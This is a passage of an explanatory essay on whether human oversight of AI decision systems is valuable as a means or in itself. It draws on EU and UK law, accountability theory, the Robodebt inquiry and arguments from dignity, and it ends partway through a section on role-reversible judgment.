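# Human oversight of AI: a means to ethical outcomes or an ethical requirement in itself?

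## What human oversight is, and what it means to value it as a means or in itself

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and have the power to correct, override or stop it. People oversaw automated systems before AI, as pilots did with autopilots. Human oversight became a standard requirement in AI ethics codes in the late 2010s, and the European Union has since required it by law for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and access to essential services.

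Lawmakers and ethicists broadly agree that people should oversee AI systems, but they agree much less about why. One view is that oversight matters because it leads to better decisions and leaves somebody answerable for them. Another is that a person who stands to lose something important is entitled to have another person decide, even if a machine would decide identically. Some researchers who have studied how overseers behave in practice doubt that a mandatory human reviewer protects anyone very much. If oversight is only a means, a good enough machine would make it unnecessary, and evidence that it fails would be a reason to replace it. If people are owed oversight regardless of results, neither conclusion follows so easily.

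### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman with a chronic back condition claims a disability benefit. An AI system processes her form and medical records and recommends refusal. The agency's rules require an official to approve every refusal before it goes out. The official opens the case, sees the recommendation and clicks "approve".

The click alone does not show who made the decision. The official may have read the records, weighed the doctor's letter against the eligibility rules and concluded that the woman does not qualify. If she telephoned, the official could give reasons and would stand by them. That is a human decision, because a person makes it and endorses it as their own, even after considering the machine's recommendation. Or the official may have glanced at the recommendation, noticed nothing odd and let it through, in which case the machine has in effect decided and the official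 has supervised it. The agency could also drop the click, let the system send the refusal, and give the woman a right to appeal to a person afterwards. The letter might read the same under all three arrangements, and the agency could truthfully describe each as having "human involvement".

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision can still be automated even when a human supervises the system. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed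 the tool. This does not by itself show that they failed to review the cases, because officers who studied every file carefully and agreed with a good tool would leave the same record as officers who never looked. Distinguishing a human decision from a supervised automated one requires finding out what the person did before agreeing.

Two other sets of terms are common in this field. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) explains the older set, in which people are "in the loop" when they take part in every decision the system makes and "on the loop" when they monitor its overall operation. The approving official is in the loop. A manager would be on the loop if the agency let the system issue refusals by itself while the manager watched the daily totals, ready to halt it if refusals jumped. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute,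 Laux said that people who used to be in the loop may end up on it, partly because of AI agents, which pursue goals over several steps and may act on their own recommendations.

Laux's own distinction is between first-degree and second-degree oversight. First-degree oversight is human involvement that can change an output before it takes effect. Laux says such an overseer has counterfactual influence, because the initial output could have been different with a human involved. A doctor who weighs a diagnostic tool's suggestion is a first-degree overseer. Second-degree oversight, such as reviews, audits and appeals, comes after the output and can only correct it. The two can be combined, as they are at Meta, where human moderators who decide whether a post comes down are first-degree overseers and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against removals, is a second-degree overseer of the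 whole arrangement. In the example, an official who stops a wrong refusal before it goes out spares the woman the loss, whereas a tribunal can restore her payments only after she has noticed the mistake, objected to it and quite possibly lived for months without the money.

Laux acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. Developers who set a threshold, such as the probability of fraud above which a bank's system rejects a card payment, also influence every later output. He thinks whether they count as first-degree overseers should be decided case by case. Whoever set the score below which the benefit system recommends refusal has shaped thousands of outcomes without considering any individual claimant.

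Neither vocabulary distinguishes a human decision from mere supervision. An official who studies the file and one who only clicks to approve are both in the loop, and both have first-degree power, since either could have withheld approval. In distinguishing degrees of power, Laux sets aside whether overseers use it well. But how the official used that power may be exactly what matters in deciding what a claimant is owed.

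### Means, ends and parts

A thing has instrumental value when it is valuable because of what it brings about, and final value when it is valuable for its own sake. The usual examples are money for instrumental value and happiness for final value.

People often call the latter "intrinsic" value, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983) argues that this conflates two distinctions. One is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between value that comes from the thing itself and value that comes from some other source. Something can therefore be worth having for its own sake even though its worth depends on its circumstances. So someone who thinks that a human decision has value as an end does not have to think it is good everywhere and in isolation. People don't generally feel wronged when a machine sorts their post. A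 human decision might matter for its own sake only where one party holds power over another and the stakes are high, as when a state agency rules on a disabled person's income.

There is also a relation that is easy to mistake for that of means to end. A constitutive part makes up some of a valued thing instead of causing it. The slow movement of a symphony does not bring the symphony about; it is some of the symphony. Suppose that fair treatment by a public agency is valuable, and that having a person consider your case is one of the things fair treatment consists in. Then an agency that removes the person has removed some of the fairness, even if nothing further down the line changes. One can replace a means with any other means that has the same effect, and lose nothing. A part offers no such freedom. (Laux also uses the word "constitutive", for first-degree oversight, but he means that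 human judgement goes into making the decision. Whether it is part of anything valuable is a separate matter.)

People who argue for oversight do not always say whether they value it as a means or in itself. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) collect three arguments from the literature: humans can offset a system's errors and biases, they can be held legally liable, and they bring empathy to a decision. To illustrate empathy, they describe a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong, learns of a learning disability or trouble at home, and arranges extra time or support. In their account, empathy is a means to a fairer result because it uncovers facts that a rigid standard would miss. But a reader could also think that the teacher owed the student the conversation whether or not it turned up anything useful.

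### Why "required" does not mean "valuable in itself"

Many countries require drivers to wear seat belts, and a parent who leaves a child unbuckled does something morally wrong as well as illegal. But people value seat belts only because they protect passengers. If a car protected its passengers equally well without belts, there would be no reason to require them. So even a strict moral requirement can rest entirely on instrumental value. Conversely, an unhurried, friendly talk between the official and the claimant might be good in itself even if nobody owes it to her.

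A law can therefore mandate human oversight whether oversight is valuable in itself or only as a means, and showing that it is only a means does not show that it is optional. The dispute is over what justifies the requirement. Even if oversight has final value, the requirement need not be absolute. A duty to provide a human decision could well be what philosophers call pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it. An agency that must get emergency payments out overnight after a flood might be right to let a machine decide, while still failing to give people something that it would ordinarily owe them.

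### The matching test

To help distinguish the rationales, suppose the machine always decided as a good human would. Would the applicant still be missing anything they were owed?

The machine is compared with a conscientious, well-informed official who has enough time, rather than with an average one. Its decision must also match the official's in each case. A machine with the same overall error rate as the official, but whose errors affected different people, would fail this condition, and the people it wrongly refused would have an ordinary complaint about the outcome.

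Someone who answers that nothing is missing thinks the human was there to get the decision right. But answering that something is missing does not yet show that a human decision has final value, because the missing thing could be another useful effect, such as the woman getting reasons she can follow or having someone to hold to account. So the test needs a second round, in which the agency gives her clear reasons, puts a named person in charge who answers for the system, and compensates her if anything goes wrong. If she still lacks something she was owed, its value does not come from these effects.

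The test does not apply equally well to the three arrangements in the benefit case. If the machine matches perfectly, a supervisor never has a good reason to intervene and an appeal never changes a result, so whatever these add must come from something other than corrections. A human decision is different because its value may lie in a person considering the woman's circumstances and taking responsibility for the refusal, which can happen or not without changing the result. People who think something would be missing therefore have reason to ask for much more than a person clicking to approve the result.

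The test assumes that the machine matches a good human, but a real agency has to find out whether it does, and one way is to have people check the outputs. Someone can therefore consistently believe that nothing would be missing in the imagined case and still insist on close oversight of every system now in use.

People's intuitions about the answer differ. One natural reaction is that the woman wanted a correct ruling on her claim and has received one. Another is that nobody has really ruled on it and that this slights her as a person, which is roughly the thought behind arguments from dignity. The test does not settle which reaction is right, but it clarifies how they differ.

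### The purposes that the rules state

One might hope that the legal texts would show which rationale their drafters had in mind. Mostly they contain both.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The guidelines are not binding. The passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* derives oversight from the principle of respect for human autonomy, which sounds like a duty owed to persons as such. But the guidelines' wording in *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text on the same requirement, also describes oversight as a way to prevent a system from undermining autonomy or having other adverse effects. The PANELFIT passage refers to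 supporting "the user's agency", and in the benefit case the user is the official, not the claimant. A rule that protected the official's freedom to disagree with the machine would help the claimant only indirectly.

The EU's AI Act is binding and appears to have a narrower aim. Under Article 14(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight of high-risk systems must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Corrêa and colleagues point out that autonomy, which is prominent in the 2019 guidelines, does not appear as an aim. The rest of the article reads like safety engineering. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two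 competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Requiring a second person makes sense if the purpose is to catch errors, but it is harder to explain if the purpose is only that a human should decide, since one person would be enough.

The instrumental wording of Article 14(2) may also cover the view that oversight is valuable in itself. "Fundamental rights" in EU law include human dignity, as the gloss in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes. If a refusal that no person has considered is itself an affront to dignity, then human involvement prevents a "risk to fundamental rights" just by taking place. Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding preamble, also returns to the language of the guidelines. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, human agency and oversight means that AI serves people,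 "respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and works in a way that humans can control. The instrumental view also appears in the drafts. Laux reports that during the negotiations the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risks or harm performance. Such a limit makes sense if oversight is only a means, but the enacted article does not include it.

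None of this binds the benefit agency yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III of the Act, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The earlier date applies to a system that screens benefit claims, because Annex III covers access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

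Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and takes a different form. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Because the right holds even when the system is accurate, a claimant could invoke it against a system that passed the matching test. To that extent, it looks like something owed in itself. But where an exception applies, the person can still typically obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These are ways to correct mistakes, which Laux calls second-degree oversight.

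Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a nominal human is enough to take a decision outside Article 22, an agency can escape it by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. Laux cites the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, which responded that oversight should be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice later took up a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment.

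Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the Article 22 that the United Kingdom had inherited with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define this phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. For many significant decisions, an organisation may now let the machine decide, provided that it informs the person affected, lets her make representations, and enables her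 to obtain human intervention afterwards and to contest the result.

The disability claim would probably face a stricter rule because it depends on health data, one of the special categories that data protection law protects most closely. Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the processing. The second requires a substantial public interest that justifies the processing, and the decision must also be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. So the agency could not simply remove its official, though Parliament could pass a law that allowed it to. The Act gives no reason for treating health data differently, and the rule is consistent with two explanations. Errors and discrimination may do more damage when decisions involve health data,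 or decisions about someone's body and illness may be ones that a person ought to make.

Official guidance in Britain leans towards valuing oversight as a means. The December 2025 version of the government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* places oversight under accountability, along with routes to challenge decisions, and calls for it "where this is necessary". It places dignity under fairness, as a quality that outputs and decisions should have, including those that automated processes help to produce. Under this arrangement, an automated decision to refuse a claim could respect the claimant's dignity if its content and effects were right.

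The word "meaningful", on which much of this law depends, covers both ideas. An EDPS paper, which disclaims any legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, nobody could meaningfully oversee a machine that already decided as well as a good human, because there would be nothing left to improve. The UK test instead concerns a person's part in taking the decision. An official who read the whole file, thought it through and reached the same answer as the machine could satisfy it.

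## Oversight as a means to better decisions and to accountability

The disability claim illustrates the case for oversight as a means. The AI system has a form and a set of medical records, and unless somebody has entered the information, it cannot take into account that the doctor's letter predates a failed operation or that the woman misread the question about walking. An official can phone her and ask. The official can also stop a refusal before she loses any money. Because a computer repeats a faulty rule in every case that fits it, an official who sees the same odd mistake in six files can also halt the whole batch. If the refusal goes out and turns out to be wrong, the woman has somebody to ask about it.

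These reasons for oversight do not depend on a view about dignity. They also explain why oversight seems important when a mistake could wrongly deny someone an income, which is serious and slow to put right, but pointless when a mistake would only misfile a newsletter.

Human oversight can have two different benefits, which people often treat as one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for oversight, that people can step in when a system fails, and an ethical one, that oversight "ensures accountability". "Ensures" is too strong, because either benefit can occur without the other.

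### Preventing a wrong decision and answering for one

Suppose the official notices that the system has misread a date and changes the refusal to an award, but makes no record of the error. The woman gets the right decision, but nobody can later find out what went wrong, and the next claimant with a similar letter may be wrongly refused. Now suppose that a different official signs the refusal by mistake, but records her reasons carefully. The woman appeals, a tribunal questions the official and rejects her reasoning, and the agency pays the arrears and rewrites its guidance. The accountability process has worked very well, but the woman has still gone months without the money.

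Better decisions and accountability usually support each other, since officials who expect questions tend to take more care. But they can conflict, for example when an agency requires reasons for overriding a system but not for accepting its output. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that if overseers have to file a report whenever they override a system, those who doubt they could explain an override may let the output stand.

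### The steps of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about EU institutions, Bovens defines accountability as a specific relationship, whereas people often use the word to mean little more than good government. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. In the case of the refused claim, an overseer can add something at each step of this process.

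The actor may be a person or an organisation. Outsiders often cannot tell who in a large organisation contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. An AI system adds more contributors, including its developers and whoever set the score for refusal. Having an official decide the case gives outsiders someone to name. But Bovens thinks the most morally adequate approach is to judge individuals by what they actually contributed. By that standard, an official with fifteen seconds per file bears little responsibility, even if the agency would find it convenient to blame her. A forum can also treat the agency itself as the actor and avoid searching for an individual culprit.

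The official who approves refusals cannot be the forum for her own decisions, but other overseers can be. She is a first-degree overseer in Laux's terms and an actor in Bovens's. A tribunal that hears appeals is a second-degree overseer and a forum. "Human oversight" therefore covers both the people who must account for decisions and the people to whom they account.

An official can give the forum reasons for a decision only if she had them when she made it. If she read the file, she can say which records persuaded her and which rule she applied. But if she approved the system's recommendation without reading the file, she can honestly say only that the system recommended refusal and she saw no cause to object. Anything more would be a justification she composed afterwards. A note written at the time of the decision helps the forum distinguish her original reasons from later justifications.

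A person's clearest advantage over a printed statement is that she can be questioned. The tribunal can ask why she gave the doctor's letter less weight than the form, then ask a question nobody foresaw. The tribunal makes its own judgement, but that judgement depends on her answers. With a record of what she knew and what her instructions were, it can decide whether she was careless or the agency gave her a bad rule.

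The consequences may be formal, such as fines and disciplinary measures, or informal, such as bad publicity, and in some cases the forum can block or amend the decision. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone suffers them, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Here the official can make the correction by reopening the claim and paying the arrears, and she also has a career and a reputation at stake. The system has no career or reputation to lose, though the agency does have a budget and a reputation.

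Bovens argues that accountability in this sense comes after the fact. He distinguishes it from control, which also includes orders, incentives and other ways of directing conduct in advance. An official who stops a wrong refusal has controlled the system, but nobody has accounted for anything yet. First-degree oversight therefore prevents harm directly, while it serves accountability only by leaving someone who can explain the decision later.

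### Supplying evidence against an organisation

An overseer can also serve accountability as a witness, without being the person who answers for the decisions. Suppose the manager who watches the agency's daily totals sees that refusals for back conditions have doubled since a software update. She made none of those decisions, but if she passes the figures to an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee, they can question the head of the agency about them. Bovens says that transparency is instrumental for accountability but not constitutive of it. Her figures, likewise, contribute to accountability only once they reach a forum that will examine them.

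Combining the two roles in one person can undermine both. An official who expects punishment for every wrong refusal she approved has a reason to keep quiet when she notices a pattern of them. The roles also call for different positions in the organisation. Someone who answers for a decision needs authority over it, while a good witness needs to see many cases and have some protection from the people whose conduct she exposes.

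### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI creates a deeper difficulty, because nobody may deserve the blame for what a system does. Andreas Matthias named this problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually has that control. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither could have predicted, and then it seems unfair to blame either of them.

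Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that if such a weapon committed an atrocity, nobody could fairly be held responsible, because its programmers could not have foreseen the choice, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. He holds that waging war justly requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

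An obvious remedy is to require a person to approve the system's output before it takes effect. Requiring an official to approve every refusal makes her responsible if she can recognise a bad refusal and stop it. If she can't, the agency has someone to name, but the ignorance that excused the manufacturer also excuses her, so by Matthias's own principle the gap remains.

The gap may matter less for accountability than for blame. Even if nobody could have predicted a particular error, the agency can explain why it chose the system and how it tested it, face questions about both, and compensate the woman. This response meets Bovens's definition, with the agency as the actor. It would probably not satisfy Sparrow for wartime killing, where he wants a person who can justly bear responsibility, but it seems much more adequate for a refused benefit.

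### When an overseer is effective

Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, and that the first three also make the overseer morally responsible.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The benefit official has it if withholding approval stops the refusal, but not if the system sends the letter after 24 hours regardless or her supervisor reverses every override. Sterz and colleagues call such merely apparent choices "pseudo-options".

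Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The official needs to see the medical records as well as the recommendation, understand the eligibility rules, and have some idea of where the system tends to go wrong. She also needs time. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops, so they show how the task felt to participants but not how often overseers fail.

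Self-control means that the official can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. By the two-hundredth file of the day, an official may have every power and document she needs and still be unable to use them properly.

Fitting intentions suit the overseer's role. The official should want to prevent wrong refusals while giving suitable weight to other interests, such as the taxpayer's. If her bonus depends on how many cases she clears, she may instead want to clear as many as possible.

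This last condition again separates prevention from responsibility, because only prevention requires it. An official who knowingly approves bad refusals in order to meet a target satisfies the first three conditions, so she is fully responsible but useless as a safeguard. Moral responsibility is also not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense. A conscientious official who meets all four conditions would be responsible for her decisions even if there were no tribunal and nobody ever asked her about them.

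Sterz and colleagues start from the assumption, cited from earlier work, that oversight "should not be an end in itself". They treat reducing risk as its main objective and define effectiveness accordingly, but grant that someone who started from another objective, such as human autonomy, might define it differently. Their account is therefore a good guide to what oversight needs to reduce risk, but it isn't evidence that reducing risk is its only purpose. Someone who thinks the agency owes the woman a human decision would also want an official who has the file, the time and the power to say no.

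### What Robodebt removed

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The process followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government taking people out of decisions about benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it happened.

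*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of the earlier practice. The department compared the income recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay details. The department could raise a debt only after this process.

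Under Robodebt, the discrepancy itself became grounds for a debt unless the recipient could explain it. If the recipient did not respond, could not account for the difference, or only confirmed the annual total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Suppose a student claimed a benefit for the first half of the year, when she had no income, and then earned 13,000 dollars in the second half. The system would spread her earnings over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully declared nothing. If that income was enough to reduce her benefit, the system would find that she owed money. The law, however, based entitlement on what people actually received in each fortnight.

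The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, when its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online version, had debts based on averaging. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

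A human reviewer would have prevented these false debts only by finding out what people had really earned, as the department's compliance officers used to do. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summarised the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but a human who approved debts without investigating them would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff rather than software handled the cases, and it still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. An official who applies the same false assumption as the software produces the same false debt.

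The decisions that mattered most came earlier and higher up. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be lawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not, did not mention averaging, and claimed, falsely according to the Commission, that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, but the government defended the scheme and kept it running until November 2019.

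There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the rule was simple enough for people to predict what it would do, and some had done so in writing. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, people near the top had the power to stop the scheme and enough knowledge to see why they should, but they seem to have lacked the intention. A compliance officer could have helped individuals but had no authority to abolish the rule.

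### Logs, appeals and liability as substitutes

If oversight is only a means, other arrangements might serve the same purpose. An audit log could record which data the system used and which rule it applied, often more reliably than an official could remember them. That would have been an improvement on the Robodebt notices, which did not explain how the department had calculated the debts. But someone would still have to examine the log, and a tribunal could not learn from it why somebody thought the rule was fair.

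An appeal body supplies the forum, the judgement and the correction. Australia had one, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier decisions rejected averaging while the scheme carried on. Winning an appeal cancelled one person's debt but did nothing for people who never appealed, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients even contacted the department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, but officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When he pressed for it, they sent it with an explanation that the Commission found to be untrue.

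Liability gives organisations a reason to be careful, and it can work without identifying a guilty individual. A class action ended in a settlement in 2020, and the government reduced the averaged debts to zero. Carney puts the total cost at 2.4 billion Australian dollars, including a further settlement in 2025. These measures used public money to compensate people for some of the harm years after it happened. Consequences for individuals also came late. The New Daily (2024) reported in September that four people still in the public service had received sanctions ranging from reprimands to fines and demotions.

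The Royal Commission mostly tried to make these substitutes work better. It recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, access to the underlying rules for independent experts, and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. It also wanted the agency to bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention, and it recommended a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. None of its 57 recommendations would require a person to approve every automated decision. The closest is that staff should speak to a recipient before removing a vulnerability marker from their file. Carney thinks recent reforms have restored adequate routes for individual complaints but neglected harms that a system does to many people at once.

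So the substitutes can cover most of what Bovens means by accountability, as long as they work together and somebody acts on what they reveal. They are weaker at prevention, because an appeal or a lawsuit begins only after the letter has arrived. An agency could partly make up for this with careful testing before launch, or with a rule that a discrepancy can only trigger an inquiry. But for the foreseeable future, a person will often have to carry out that inquiry.

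### Oversight as a part of accountability

The discussion so far has treated accountability as useful, and Bovens mostly does too. He says it helps voters control officials, restrains abuses of power, and makes agencies learn. He does not argue that accountability is valuable for its own sake. His remark that it has become "a goal in itself" describes how an administrative tool became a symbol of good government.

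Someone could still argue that accountability matters for its own sake. If an agency always decided correctly but refused to explain itself, many people would think it wronged a woman even when it rightly turned her down, because those who hold power over someone owe that person an account of how they use it. A sceptic can reply that the explanation she lacks would be useful after all, since without it she cannot check the decision or plan around it. But suppose the sceptic is wrong and she has a claim to accountability for its own sake.

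Human oversight might then be required because it is part of what accountability is, and have no independent value. A person who checked outputs in an agency that answered to nobody would add no accountability. But an accountable agency could not replace oversight with something else that had the same effects.

It is hard to show that oversight is a constitutive part of accountability. Bovens's definition requires a forum, so if the tribunal is the only body to which the agency answers, removing the tribunal removes the accountability. Some second-degree oversight therefore has a good claim to be constitutive. But the definition doesn't require a person to check outputs before they take effect. The agency can be the actor, and its director can explain to the tribunal how the agency chose, tested and corrected the system, even if the director has never looked at a claimant's file.

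A defender of the argument can narrow it to the claim that the agency owes the woman an account of why it refused her, whereas the director has given an account of a procurement policy. Suppose the rules require a judgement about how far her pain limits the work she can do. Justifying that judgement means giving the reasons on which somebody made it. If nobody made it, the director can only work out reasons that would have supported the refusal. On this view, even the second round of the matching test would not give the woman what she is owed, because nobody had acted on the reasons she received. A person who merely supervised the output would not help much either, since a supervisor's reasons are reasons for not intervening.

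The agency could reply that it let a well-tested system apply published criteria, and that it can justify doing so. This reply seems strong where the criteria are arithmetical, as they were for fortnightly income, and weaker where they require judgement about a particular person's life. Whether it succeeds in those cases depends on whether the woman is entitled to a refusal based on reasons somebody actually had about her, or only to one that good reasons would support.

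## A human decision as something owed in itself

If the woman is owed more than a refusal that good reasons would support, someone needs to explain what else she is owed and why. Susienka (2026) gives one of the fullest answers in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that some decisions treat a person unjustly when no human has taken responsibility for them, even if human experts agree that the machine was right.

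### Respect for the person on the receiving end

Susienka, a philosopher, writes mainly about judges and doctors. She distinguishes their decisions from those of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where people may have no time to take back control. A judge does have time, and she already has duties to the defendant in front of her. Susienka's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some roles carry duties to particular people. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom, and a doctor owes care to her own patients.
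2. When someone in such a role makes a decision that could change a person's life, these duties include recognition respect.
3. Showing recognition respect in such a decision requires a moral agent who bears its moral weight.
4. AI systems cannot bear moral weight.
5. So a person whose case an AI system decides misses out on respect that they had a claim to, even if the decision is correct.

Recognition respect, a term from Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. Darwall distinguishes it from appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements. Most people have more appraisal respect for a skilled surgeon than for a swindler, but both are equally owed recognition respect.

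In Susienka's phrase, a judge is "bearing the moral weight" of a ten-year prison sentence when she understands what it would mean for this defendant, endorses it as her own judgement and accepts responsibility for it. If she reads out a sentence that a program has calculated, without making it her own, she is only reporting a decision. Susienka also expects a life-changing decision to affect the person who makes it, writing that it "ought not leave us cold".

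This problem differs from the responsibility gap. In Susienka's cases there may be no mistake to blame anyone for, and the duty clearly belonged to the judge, who passed the work to something that could not fulfil that duty.

That respect requires someone to bear the weight is probably the argument's most contestable claim. Darwall's account partly supports it, because if respect consists in giving weight to something in deliberation, someone has to deliberate. But the people who design and buy a benefits system deliberate too. Suppose they thought hard about what disabled claimants deserve, tested the system for years, and chose it because it treated claimants better than tired officials had. They seem to have taken the claimants seriously as people. Susienka could answer that they respected claimants as a group but had a duty to each one. She says that recognition fails when responsibility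 is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges carrying it. So the agency's director can answer for the system in Bovens's sense, but that would not be enough for Susienka.

Her reasons for thinking that AI cannot bear the weight are more familiar. She accepts that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the shared vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another. She cites an article about autonomous weapons by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), who hold that moral judgement requires capacities such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration. A program can adjust a number because a defendant has two small children, but on their view it does not see the children as a reason to hesitate.

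If Susienka is right, having a human decide is part of respecting the defendant, not a means to that respect. Her argument therefore does not depend on outcomes, and applies even if an AI passes exactly the sentence a good judge would have passed. But the requirement can be outweighed. Susienka accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and asks people who choose it to recognize what they are giving up.

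### What deciding does for those who decide

Susienka's second argument is that people who hand decisions over to AI degrade their own dignity as well as the defendant's. She thinks that taking responsibility for oneself and one's society is part of living with dignity, and that people who stop doing it may lose the ability to do it.

Susienka applies this to citizens generally as well as to judges. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together, and the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Someone who applies a rule to one person after another keeps facing that question. Suppose the benefit rules treat anyone who can walk 200 metres as fit for work. An official who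 has personally refused 30 people in obvious pain may start telling her managers that the rule is a bad one, while a machine would go on applying it. Susienka also mentions more dramatic cases, such as Americans who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquit people whom the law would convict.

Much of this is about effects other than whether a particular decision is correct. Officials might lose their skill, citizens might lose interest, and bad laws might last longer. All of this could happen gradually even if a machine passed the matching test in every case. But these are predictions, and Susienka offers little evidence for them. The opposite is also possible, since a judge with fewer routine cases might think harder about the difficult ones.

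One part of the argument does not depend on such predictions. If exercising judgement is part of a dignified life, people who stop exercising it have already lost something. But this does not give the woman with the back condition a claim of her own, since it would be strange to tell her that an official must decide her case because it is good for the official. The argument works better as a reason for a society to keep people in certain jobs. Because that reason concerns everyone, a claimant who was happy to let the machine decide could not waive it on others' behalf.

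### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for the missing element in the relationship between the parties. They argue that people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict a stranger of theft is bound by the same law, and another jury could later try her. They think this gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, because the people who impose the law are also subject to it. They consider this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim that juries arose because of it.

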